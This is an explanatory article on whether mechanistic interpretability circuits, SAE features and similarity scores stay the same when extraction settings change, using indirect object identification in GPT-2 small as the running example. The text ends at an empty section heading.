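# Which Summaries of a Neural Mechanism Survive Changes in Extraction Method

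## What is extracted from a model, and what can change the result?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers record a trained model's internal values, change some of them, and observe how the output changes. A language model performs too many operations to describe in full, so researchers publish summaries, each consisting of a small set of connections, a handful of numbered parts, or a few directions in the space of internal values that they argue perform one task. The most common summary is the circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, defines a circuit as a part of the model's computation graph, in which nodes represent pieces of the model and edges represent the information that flows between them.

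Two researchers who summarise the same model on the same task can end up with different circuits. Following one sentence through one small model helps show how.

### The model as a graph

GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter language model from 2019, is a transformer, the architecture behind current chat assistants. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and starts each token position off with a vector, a list of numbers called an embedding. Twelve layers then add to that vector. Each layer holds twelve attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and one MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately. Every one of these components reads the running vector and adds its output back in. The running vector is the residual stream, and at any layer it is a plain sum:

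residual stream = embeddings + outputs of all earlier heads + outputs of all earlier MLP blocks

A component's input is a sum, so an analyst can isolate the term that one earlier component contributed and treat it as a connection between the two, even when they are eight layers apart. The components are the nodes of the graph, and these connections are its edges.

An attention head takes input in three places: the query (computed at the current position), the key (computed at other positions and matched against the query) and the value (the information copied across). Analysts usually give each its own incoming edges. Heads in the first layer can read only the embeddings, and each further layer adds thirteen possible sources. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) continues this count through to the output and reports 32,491 edges among 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks, the input and the output.

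That figure depends on how one defines the graph. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out that the nodes could just as well be single neurons, or could be split by token position. Circuits extracted from graphs defined differently are hard to compare.

### One task at five levels

The running example is the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild*, using fifteen sentence templates filled with random names, places and things. They measured success by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. Across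 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged a logit difference of 3.56 and scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, describes IOI as the most-replicated task in that literature, so it is a good place to look for disagreement.

Wang and colleagues explained the behaviour with 26 attention heads in seven classes. In the running prompt, duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", attend back to the first one and signal the repetition. S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) pass that signal to the end of the sentence. The name-mover heads there copy whatever name they attend to, and the signal steers their attention away from "John", so they copy "Mary". Previous-token heads and induction heads provide a second way to detect the repetition. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely. Backup name movers copy the name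 instead when the regular name movers are missing.

One can describe this mechanism at several levels:

- An edge is one connection, for example from the output of head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) to the query input of head 9.9.
- A component is all of head 9.9, whatever it reads and wherever its output goes.
- A neuron is one unit inside an MLP block. Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward units of explanation. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks alone: removing any single one after the first did little harm, though removing all of them after the first broke the task.
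- A feature is a direction in activation space, which an analyst obtains by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. One could imagine an entry that is active on repeated names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) is a study of IOI in GPT-2 small at this level.
- A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions. Wang and colleagues showed that the S-inhibition heads transmit two signals, the repeated name and the position where it first stood, with position having the larger effect. An analyst might look for the subspace that holds the position signal without caring which axes describe it.

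Researchers do not agree on what "feature" means. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, use it for any subspace, and Barez and colleagues use it more broadly still. The narrow sense, one direction from one trained dictionary, lets researchers count features and match them up.

The architecture defines the edges, components and neurons, so head 9.9 is the same object for every analyst of GPT-2 small. Features and subspaces require a further round of fitting. Because no operation in the residual stream marks out preferred axes, two analysts may select from different lists of candidates.

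### One activation patch, step by step

Nearly all circuit evidence rests on activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run of the model into another and measures the effect on the output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. Here is the procedure for head 8.6, with invented logit differences of about the right size.

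1. Run the clean prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", and store the output of head 8.6 at every position. Suppose "Mary" scores 3.5 above "John".
2. Run a corrupted prompt in which "Mary" replaces the second "John". The right answer is now "John", and the same difference, Mary minus John, comes out at −3.5. The two prompts have the same number of tokens, so their positions line up.
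3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of head 8.6 with the stored clean values, and let all later layers compute as usual. Suppose the difference is now −2.1.

The patch has moved the output by 1.4 out of a possible 7, so the normalised effect is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (−2.1 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.2

A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. The analyst repeats the third run for the other 143 heads and looks for outliers. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected when its effect is two standard deviations from the average.

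An effect of 0.2 shows that head 8.6's output differs between the two prompts in a way that influences the answer. The repetition may have been detected in an earlier layer, since the stored output already reflects every earlier layer's work on the clean prompt. To narrow this down, Wang and colleagues used path patching, which changes only what one component sends along a chosen route.

The direction of the patch can also change the result. The example above is denoising, which patches clean values into a corrupted run and tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising patches corrupted values into a clean run and tests whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use toy circuits to show that the two tests can give different results for the same component. If an output needs both A and B,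 restoring A alone achieves nothing, while corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone recovers the behaviour, and corrupting it alone has no effect. IOI has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads compensated. A naive reading of that experiment would be that the name movers hardly matter.

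A patch can reveal only what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt determines what the patch can test. The examples below are some of the corruptions Heimersheim and Nanda list for IOI, with each prompt shortened to its three names.

| Clean: John, Mary, John | What a patch can trace |
|---|---|
| John, Mary, Mary | The indirect object's name and its position |
| Mary, John, Mary | Its name only, since it still stands second |
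| John, Mary, Alice | What is special to the task, such as a repeated name |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | All relevant components |

Ablation means replacing an activation to see what depends on it, and patching with values from another prompt is one kind. The crudest kind, zero ablation, sets the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average value of earlier ones, so they used mean ablation, which replaces each activation with its average over other sentences. An average over ordinary IOI prompts would still contain the information that some name appears twice, so they averaged over sentences with three different names.

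Another option is to add random noise to the embeddings of a key word. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with name replacement on IOI and found that the two methods identified different heads. With probability as the metric, replacement detected one of three name movers and neither of two duplicate-token heads, while noise detected no name movers and one duplicate-token head. Noise also made head 0.10, which helps with the task on clean prompts, appear to hurt it. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in a state that ordinary text never produces, and they recommend replacement. Replacement seems right for this task, though it again requires choosing which name to put in.

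### From single patches to a circuit

Patching 32,491 edges one at a time is slow, and the resulting list of effects doesn't specify which edges belong in the circuit. Automated methods differ in how they select those edges.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the method of Conmy and colleagues, starts with the whole graph and prunes edges, working backwards from the output. At each node, it tests the incoming edges one at a time by replacing the edge's value with the value from the corrupted prompt. It then measures how much further the output distribution has moved from the full model's, usually by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If the increase is smaller than a threshold τ, the edge is permanently removed. Later tests run on the pruned graph, so the order of testing can matter, and Conmy and colleagues report one task where it changed their results.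 The type of ablation also mattered. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, where the correct circuits are known, ACDC did badly with corrupted activations but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the experiments with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, take the gradient, meaning the rate at which the metric changes as an activation changes, and extend it in a straight line:

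score of an edge = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient at the clean activation

Two forward passes and one backward pass yield the scores for every edge. The analyst averages them over many prompt pairs and keeps the k edges with the largest absolute values. The scores can be poor estimates of real patching effects. On a Python documentation completion task, Syed and colleagues found that the scores explained only about a quarter of the variance in those effects (R² = 0.27). Even so, EAP matched human-found circuits better than ACDC did overall. A rough estimate can still rank edges usefully, at least where the human-found circuit is a fair standard, which Syed and colleagues doubt.

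A straight line fails worst where the curve happens to be flat. If the gradient is zero at the clean activation, EAP gives the edge a score of zero, however much a full corruption would change the output. With KL divergence as the metric this happens to every edge, because the unaltered model sits exactly at the minimum. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with this by borrowing integrated gradients from earlier work on input attribution. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings of the corrupted and clean prompts in several proportions, computes the gradient at each blend and uses the average:

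score of an edge = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · average gradient over m blends

They found m = 5 steps sufficient. They also replaced the top-k rule with a greedy search, then deleted any node left without an incoming or outgoing edge. So the published versions of EAP and EAP-IG differ in how they select edges as well as how they score them. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduces a newer variant, CEAP, which weights the gradient at each step by how far the activation moved in that step, whereas EAP-IG weights all steps equally.

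Mask learning treats the whole selection as one optimisation problem. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) gives every edge a mask value z between 0 and 1, and the receiving node gets z times the clean activation plus 1 − z times the corrupted one. The model's weights stay frozen. Gradient descent adjusts all the mask values together to keep the output close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. At the end, a cut-off such as 0.5 on z determines which edges are kept.

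These procedures would disagree even if each worked flawlessly. If two edges carry the same information and either is enough, corrupting them one at a time in the intact model makes both seem unimportant. ACDC deletes whichever edge it tests first and then has to keep the other. Mask learning can satisfy its objective with either edge, and which one survives may depend on incidental details of the optimisation. This is a realistic concern because IOI has backup heads.

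### What the analyst chooses, and what chance chooses

An extraction setting is any choice that belongs to the analysis and not to the model. For the running example the analyst has to fix at least the following:

- how to draw the graph, including whether to separate token positions
- the prompts: which templates, which names, how many sentences
- the corrupted prompts and the kind of ablation
- the metric, such as logit difference, probability or KL divergence
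- the extraction method, along with details like the order of edges or the number of blends
- the cut-off, whether a threshold, a number of edges or a target sparsity
- the seed for anything random in the procedure

Mahale crossed seven extraction choices for IOI in GPT-2 small, taking every option from published code. This gave 18,480 planned combinations, each of which would look normal in a methods section.

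Wu and colleagues separate two ways of changing the prompts. An analyst can resample, drawing new sentences from the same templates, or rephrase, putting the same task into other templates. The variation from resampling resembles ordinary sampling error, and more data may reduce it. Rephrasing may engage a different part of the model, in which case more data from the old templates will not help.

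"Seed" is just as slippery, because three kinds of randomness go by that name.

The extraction seed controls the randomness in analysing a fixed model. In Mahale's grid, it determines which prompts are sampled. In the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, the mask values involve random draws during optimisation. ACDC and EAP have no random step of their own, so a second run with the same prompts and settings should give the same result. A claim that a circuit is "stable across seeds" therefore means little unless we know what the seed controlled.

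The training seed of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) sets the starting point from which it learns its dictionary of features. A different seed may produce different features from the same language model, and any circuit built from those features would then differ too.

The model training seed determines the language model's initial weights and often the order of its training data, so changing it produces a different network. Because the heads within a layer are interchangeable before training, head 9.9 in one network is no more likely to match head 9.9 in a retrained copy than to match any other head in that layer.

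Extraction settings, including extraction seeds and SAE seeds, affect whether two analyses of the same model agree, while model training seeds affect whether two models agree with each other. These questions are easy to confuse because both are answered by comparing two circuits and counting what they share.

Interpreting a comparison between models requires knowing how much the results vary between analyses of the same model. Suppose two analyses of GPT-2 small shared a tenth of their edges. Finding the same overlap between GPT-2 small and a retrained copy would not be evidence that the two networks work differently, since the analysis alone produces that much disagreement. High agreement can also mislead, because a method without a random step will reproduce its own errors exactly, and a method that favours certain kinds of edge could make two different models look alike. According to Joshi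 and colleagues, an ablation result supports a claim about the effect of that ablation on the prompts tested. Determining whether the same circuit would appear under another ablation, or in another model, requires separate evidence for each.

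## How is agreement measured, and how much would chance give?

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, extracted two subgraphs of GPT-2 small that both solve IOI with 100% accuracy. One has 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, and they share 96. The usual way to turn such counts into a single number is Jaccard overlap, the shared items divided by all items in either set:

Jaccard overlap = 96 / (1,158 + 1,289 − 96) = 96 / 2,351 = 0.041

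The scale runs from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical sets). Chen and colleagues describe an overlap of 4% as close to chance, a claim that simple arithmetic can check.

### Sets of parts

Suppose two analysts each pick k items at random from the same N. Each item in the first selection has a probability of k/N of being in the second, so the selections share k²/N items on average, and their union holds about 2k − k²/N. Dividing one by the other gives

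expected overlap ≈ (k²/N) / (2k − k²/N) = k / (2N − k)

Two random sets of 200 edges out of 32,491 therefore overlap by 200 / 64,782, or about 0.003.

Real circuits rarely have the same size. If one set holds a share p of all items and the other a share q, an item lands in both with probability pq and in at least one with probability p + q − pq. The expected overlap is the ratio of the two:

expected overlap = pq / (p + q − pq)

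Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019) proved this for sets that each item enters independently, in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*. They wanted to know which bird species live together on the islands of Vanuatu. Two species that live on nearly every island will turn up together whether or not there is any connection between them, and circuit researchers face the same difficulty.

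| Two random selections | Expected Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|
| 200 edges each, out of 32,491 | 0.003 |
| 500 edges each | 0.008 |
| 1,158 and 1,289 edges | 0.019 |
| 10,000 edges each | 0.18 |
| 70% of the nodes each | 0.54 |

For the two IOI subgraphs, chance gives an overlap of 0.019, or about 46 shared edges. They share 96, roughly twice as many. A random count would usually fall within six or seven of 46, so luck is a poor explanation, especially as the search penalised the second subgraph for reusing edges of the first. Still, 4% is a small overlap, and even an overlap well above chance can be very weak evidence that two analysts would draw the same diagram.

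Chung and colleagues subtract the expected overlap from the observed overlap. Dividing by the expected overlap is also common, but easier to get wrong. Mahale reports a mean overlap of 0.14 across all pairs of IOI circuits and calls this about 45 times chance, based on the chance value for the median circuit size of 200 edges. But the circuits range from 10 to 10,000 edges, and more than a quarter are at the upper end, where random pairs overlap by 0.18. Applying the formula to the published count of circuits at each size gives an average chance value of about 0.02, which makes the observed overlap about six times chance.

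Unequal circuit sizes also limit the maximum score. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit has a Jaccard overlap of 0.001 with it, even though the two analyses don't contradict each other.

The last row of the table matters most for comparing levels of description, because a circuit with few edges can easily involve most of the nodes. In Mahale's random baseline, a draw of 1,000 edges touches all 156 heads and MLP blocks. Two such draws, both unrelated to the task, overlap by 0.016 in edges and by 1 in components. Raw overlaps at different levels therefore cannot be compared, since heads may overlap more than edges for any two small sets of edges.

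The same caution applies to comparisons between tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits for different tasks in the Gemma-2 models overlap by 0.62 to 1.00 at the component level under EAP-IG. Neuron-level circuits overlap by at most 0.19 in any model, except for one closely related pair of tasks. If the circuits contain a tenth of the units at both levels, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.05 at each, so chance does not explain the gap. If the component circuits contain a much larger share of the units, they would overlap more by chance, which would explain some of the gap.

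Uniform random selection is only one possible baseline. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers on small synthetic proofs and compared the ten highest-scoring groups of connections. Repeating the extraction on the same model gave an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size gave 0.75 to 0.77. (The formula gives values like these when ten items are drawn from a pool of only eleven or twelve.) The overlap between a dense model and one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero was 0.163, while random selection weighted by score gave 0.155. Weighting by score is sensible because some groups may score highly in any model of that architecture. The rule for breaking ties among equally scored heads can also raise an overlap.

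### Directions and subspaces

An analyst comparing features must first decide which entries in two SAE dictionaries count as the same feature, because entry 5,012 in one has no connection with entry 5,012 in the other. The usual test is the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, the directions that the features contribute to the reconstructed activation. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, count two features as a match if the cosine is at least 0.7, and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) uses the same threshold.

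The cosine threshold of 0.7 is a convention. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and since 0.7² is 0.49, two vectors can count as a match when slightly over half of one's squared length lies outside the other's direction. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a stricter threshold lowered the share of stable features for every kind of SAE they tried but did not change their ranking.

Chance matches are not much of a worry here. Their main experiments used dictionaries of 16,384 features in the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 small. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.036 for d = 768. Searching a whole dictionary of F directions for the best match raises the expected maximum to about

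√(2 ln F / d) = √(2 × 9.70 / 768) ≈ 0.16

and this approximation errs slightly on the high side. A cosine of 0.7 is far beyond anything that random directions would produce.

Random directions are a weak baseline, though. Both dictionaries learn from the same activations, which are concentrated in some directions more than others, and that alone could make their features more similar. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, and the share of stable features collapsed across a wide range of thresholds. This control is much more informative than the random-direction baseline of 0.16 because it keeps the architecture and the SAE training and removes only what the language model has learned.

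There are several ways to count matches. The best-match rule takes the closest feature in the other dictionary, even if another feature has already claimed it. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) instead uses the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the choice made little difference in their experiments, where the two rules produced sets of matched features with an overlap of 0.978. The criterion for a successful match matters more. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three figures for one pair of dictionaries: the average best cosine, the share of features whose best cosine exceeds 0.7, and the share that passes a stricter test, in which the encoder vectors (which detect a feature) and the decoder vectors must give the same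 pairing and both have cosines above 0.7.

Whether a feature counts as "stable" also depends on the number of reruns. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable only if it reappears in at least 95% of 95 further runs, whereas the main experiments in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* require a match in both of two further runs. A feature with a 75% chance of reappearing in each run would pass the second test 56% of the time and almost never pass the first.

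Two dictionaries may also divide the same region of activation space along different axes. No single feature need match in that case, yet the subspaces spanned by the features can coincide. To measure this, an analyst projects the vectors from one run onto the subspace from the other and computes the fraction of their squared length that survives:

share captured = ‖PX‖² / ‖X‖²

Here X holds the vectors from the second run, and P is the projection onto the first run's subspace. In the usual phrase "variance captured", "variance" means the squared length.

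By chance, a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space captures k/d of the variance on average. This is because a unit vector's squared coordinates along d perpendicular axes add up to 1, and if the axes point in random directions, each squared coordinate has the same average, 1/d. In 768 dimensions, one random direction captures an average of 0.13% of the variance, 100 directions capture 13%, and 384 capture half.

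A large subspace therefore needs a high score to show agreement beyond chance. Gerasimov and colleagues report that the unstable features in their main setting have an effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions they fill) of 59% to 65% of the full 768. A random subspace of that size would capture 59% to 65% of any data on average. This chance value, k/d, holds only for a random subspace. A subspace fitted to the same layer for an unrelated purpose will usually score higher, because it will also tend to include the directions in which activations vary most. A fair test of a subspace for the position signal in IOI, for example, would compare it with a subspace fitted to another task.

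### Behaviour and activations

Sometimes the question is whether two circuits behave alike, whichever parts they contain. Equal accuracy doesn't settle it, since two circuits that are both right 60% of the time may be right about different sentences. Counting the sentences on which both succeed or both fail is better, but this count has a chance level as well. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time, independently of each other, agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of sentences. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

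κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two circuits agreed on 91% of sentences, κ would be 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. A value of 0 means no more agreement than the two accuracies imply, and 1 means complete agreement.

Geirhos and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used kappa to test whether image classifiers and people make mistakes on the same pictures. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for vision models compared with humans. Mahale's IOI circuits agree on 60% of examples, but their kappa is only 0.015. Circuits that get as many examples right as these do would agree almost as often by chance.

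Kappa uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. If one classifier mistakes a cat for a dog and another mistakes it for a lorry, they count as agreeing, and an answer that is correct by a narrow margin counts the same as one that is correct by a wide margin. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains that kappa also depends on accuracy more than its reputation suggests. If one circuit is right 95% of the time and the other 60%, they can agree on at most 65% of examples. Chance alone would give 59% agreement, so kappa cannot exceed 0.15 even if the worse circuit fails on every example that the better one does. If both circuits are perfectly accurate, the formula divides zero by zero, so kappa is undefined for the two subgraphs that Chen and colleagues found, neither of which makes a mistake.

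Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the activations of two models given the same n inputs. For each model, it builds an n-by-n table of how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs. It then subtracts the averages from each table and takes the cosine between the two tables. CKA is popular for comparing models of different widths because it doesn't require matching neurons or heads. However, it ignores rotations and overall scale, and it doesn't show which components produced the activations or whether any later layer uses them. Two models could organise names in the same way but choose between them by different mechanisms.

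CKA can be high by chance. For two sets of pure noise with n inputs and d dimensions each, it is about d / (n + d), or 0.43 for 1,000 inputs and 768 dimensions. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that model width and depth both distort raw similarity scores. They shuffle one model's inputs to break the correspondence with the other's activations, recompute the score many times, and rescale the original score so that zero marks the top of the range that shuffling usually produces. Depth matters because researchers often report the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) accounts for this by recomputing the score for every layer pair in each of 500 shuffles, so the baseline also includes the search for the best pair.

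### Stable scores and stable parts

Many papers run a method with several seeds and cite the small change in faithfulness score as evidence that the method is stable. But a stable score doesn't show that the seeds found the same circuit. With redundant heads like those in IOI, two seeds can select different heads and produce equally faithful circuits that share few or no parts.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, provide a good example of the gap. Their method learns a ranking of a model's parts by training masks of many different sizes at once, so that each smaller circuit sits inside the larger ones. They keep the top k parts, replace the rest with values from another prompt, and compute

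faithfulness = (logit difference with top k − with none) / (full model − with none)

Their main score, CPR, is the area under this curve as the circuit grows from 0.1% of the parts to all of them. It can exceed 1 because leaving out parts that work against the right answer may raise the logit difference above the full model's.

They trained the node-level version with three seeds on twelve combinations of task and model. For IOI in GPT-2 small, CPR averaged 1.70 with a standard deviation of 0.009. Compactness, a second score that gives more weight to small circuits, averaged 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.001. Most of the other results are nearly as steady, although CPR on a set of hard science questions in Llama 3.1 8B had a mean of 2.50 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The seed table reports only these two scores, not the overlap between the selected nodes. Almost identical rankings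 would fit the scores, but rankings that differ wherever the model has redundant heads might also fit them.

CPR is a particularly lenient measure because four fifths of its range covers circuits that contain more than 20% of the nodes, and at that size many different rankings include the same important heads. Arora and colleagues point out that large circuits dominate the score and that even a random ranking scores about 0.25.

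Conversely, Hanna and colleagues found that circuits with high overlap can differ in faithfulness, presumably because a few missing edges can matter a great deal. A seed table would therefore need columns for both faithfulness and overlap, with the overlap of the top k nodes at several values of k compared with k/(2N − k), approximately the overlap expected by chance. The three rankings are enough to compute these overlaps.

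## Do different extraction settings select the same edges?

EAP and EAP-IG have no random step, so their circuits change only when the prompts or the settings do. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treated a circuit as a statistical estimate with a margin of error and measured how large those changes are. They extracted circuits from GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version for IOI, subject-verb agreement (choosing the verb form that fits a singular or plural noun) and Greater-Than (predicting a later year than the one in the prompt).

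### From one edge's effect to a list of edges

On IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues patched each edge on each prompt, without any gradient approximation. Even these exact effects varied a good deal from prompt to prompt. The usual measure is the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation / |mean|

The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean effect. For example, an edge that shifts the logit difference by 0.4 on average would have a standard deviation of 0.2. Measurement error cannot explain this spread, because the patches are exact. The model relies on the edge more for some sentences than for others.

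EAP's gradient estimates of the same effects were even noisier, with a coefficient of variation often above 1. If an edge's scores follow a bell curve across prompts, about one prompt in forty gives a score with the opposite sign to the edge's average when the coefficient is 0.5, and about one in six does when it is 1.

Averaging over n prompts reduces the relative error to the coefficient divided by √n, so with 100 prompts a coefficient of 1 gives an error of 10%. An error of that size is harmless for an edge with a very high score, but it matters near the cut-off, where many edges may have almost equal scores. If a circuit keeps the top 200 edges and a fresh set of prompts swaps 25 borderline edges for 25 others, the two circuits share 175 of 225 distinct edges, an overlap of 0.78, even though every high-scoring edge remains.

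Pruning can increase the differences between the selected edge sets. The rule that Hanna and colleagues use removes any node that loses its only outgoing edge, along with that node's incoming edges. Jaccard overlap also weights marginal and crucial edges equally, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core.

### Changing only the prompts

Méloux and colleagues changed the prompts in three ways. They drew 100 bootstrap samples from the existing prompts, with repeats allowed, generated new prompts of the same kind, and paraphrased prompts. Each figure below is the average overlap between pairs of EAP-IG circuits.

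| Model and task | Resampled | Newly generated | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | not run |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | not run |
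| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | not run |

All of these scores are far above chance, since two random 20-edge circuits in GPT-2 small would overlap by 0.0003. The perfect score in the last row means little because that circuit has only one edge. It raises the published averages for resampling (0.56) and new prompts (0.79). The published average for paraphrasing (0.80) covers only the first five rows, over which resampling averages 0.43 and new prompts 0.75.

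Resampling changes the selected edges the most, which is odd because paraphrasing might engage other parts of the model. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with the sample while the general mechanism is more robust to rewording. But the circuits from resampled prompts also matched the full model much less often. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, their output differed from the full model's on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from newly generated prompts. A gap that large suggests that the original prompts differ from the generated ones in size or content, so the columns probably don't isolate the effect of resampling.

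Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are less stable in the larger models, but accuracy also complicates this comparison. The Llama circuits' output differed from the full model's on about three quarters of prompts, and few researchers would accept such a circuit as an explanation.

Other studies that redrew the examples found moderate overlap. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) extracted object-recognition circuits from vision transformers, using 128 images per object class. Circuits for the same class overlapped by 0.6 to 0.8 across samples. *CircuitSteer* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.58 to 0.77 for circuits of learned features in Gemma-2-2B. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences between their circuits to redundancy in the model, which may be right, but noise around the cut-off would produce the same numbers. Méloux and colleagues make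 a similar point about their own results: they would expect instability if the evidence were consistent with several answers, but instability doesn't prove that it is.

Different circuit sizes account for some of the disagreement. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which describes a way to train a model so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, reports a median overlap of 0.53 for IOI across three seeds, 205 times the chance level for circuits of those sizes. In the median pair, the larger circuit contains 93% of the smaller one's edges. The 0.53 and 93% figures would be consistent with the larger circuit having about 1.7 times as many edges as the smaller one. At that ratio, the overlap would be only 0.59 even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one's edges.

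Another possibility is that the prompts for one task engage several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this with entity binding, in which a prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. They varied only the position of the queried object in the list and kept the top 5% of edges each time. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, circuits for neighbouring positions overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76, and those for the first and eighth positions overlapped by 0.41, compared with about 0.03 expected by chance. The overlap falls steadily as the positions get farther apart, so noise among edges near the 5% cutoff is an unlikely explanation.

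Rai and colleagues also extracted a single circuit from an equal mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Of its edges, 28% were in both of the circuits they had found for the tasks separately, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% were in neither. So a circuit can blend mechanisms, and changing the proportions of prompts could change the blend. If so, collecting more prompts would settle which edges belong to the circuit for one mixture, but an analyst who used a different mixture would still get a different circuit.

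### Changing the method

Méloux and colleagues also held the prompts fixed and compared seven configurations. They varied how EAP or EAP-IG estimates each score, how it combines scores across prompts (sum or median), and whether it replaces activations with averages or with values from the corrupted prompt.

For IOI in GPT-2 small, three of the seven settings selected the same 20 edges. All three were versions of EAP-IG that blend the input embeddings. Plain EAP selected 12 edges, nine of them among those 20. A version of EAP-IG that blends internal activations selected five edges, only one of them among the 20. Some changes in settings therefore make almost no difference here, but changing where EAP-IG blends replaces almost the whole circuit.

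Differences in circuit size partly explain some of the lowest overlaps. For Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues report an overlap of 0.086 between one configuration's circuit and the most typical of the seven circuits, and call the two almost disjoint. The circuits have 10 and 28 edges and share three, but at those sizes the overlap could not have exceeded 0.36. For IOI in the base Llama model, an overlap of 0.016 compares a 7-edge circuit with a 448-edge circuit that contains all seven of its edges. In the instruction-tuned model, however, a 6-edge and a 9-edge IOI circuit share only one edge, so the two settings selected mostly different edges.

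When they varied several settings at once on one task in GPT-2 small, they obtained 330 circuits. Only a handful of edges appeared in more than 80% of them, but together the circuits used just 464 of the 32,491 possible edges. The circuits averaged at least 30 edges, and 330 random selections of 30 edges would have included about 8,500 different ones. Different settings therefore select from roughly the same small region of the graph but keep different edges within it.

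### Changing the ablation

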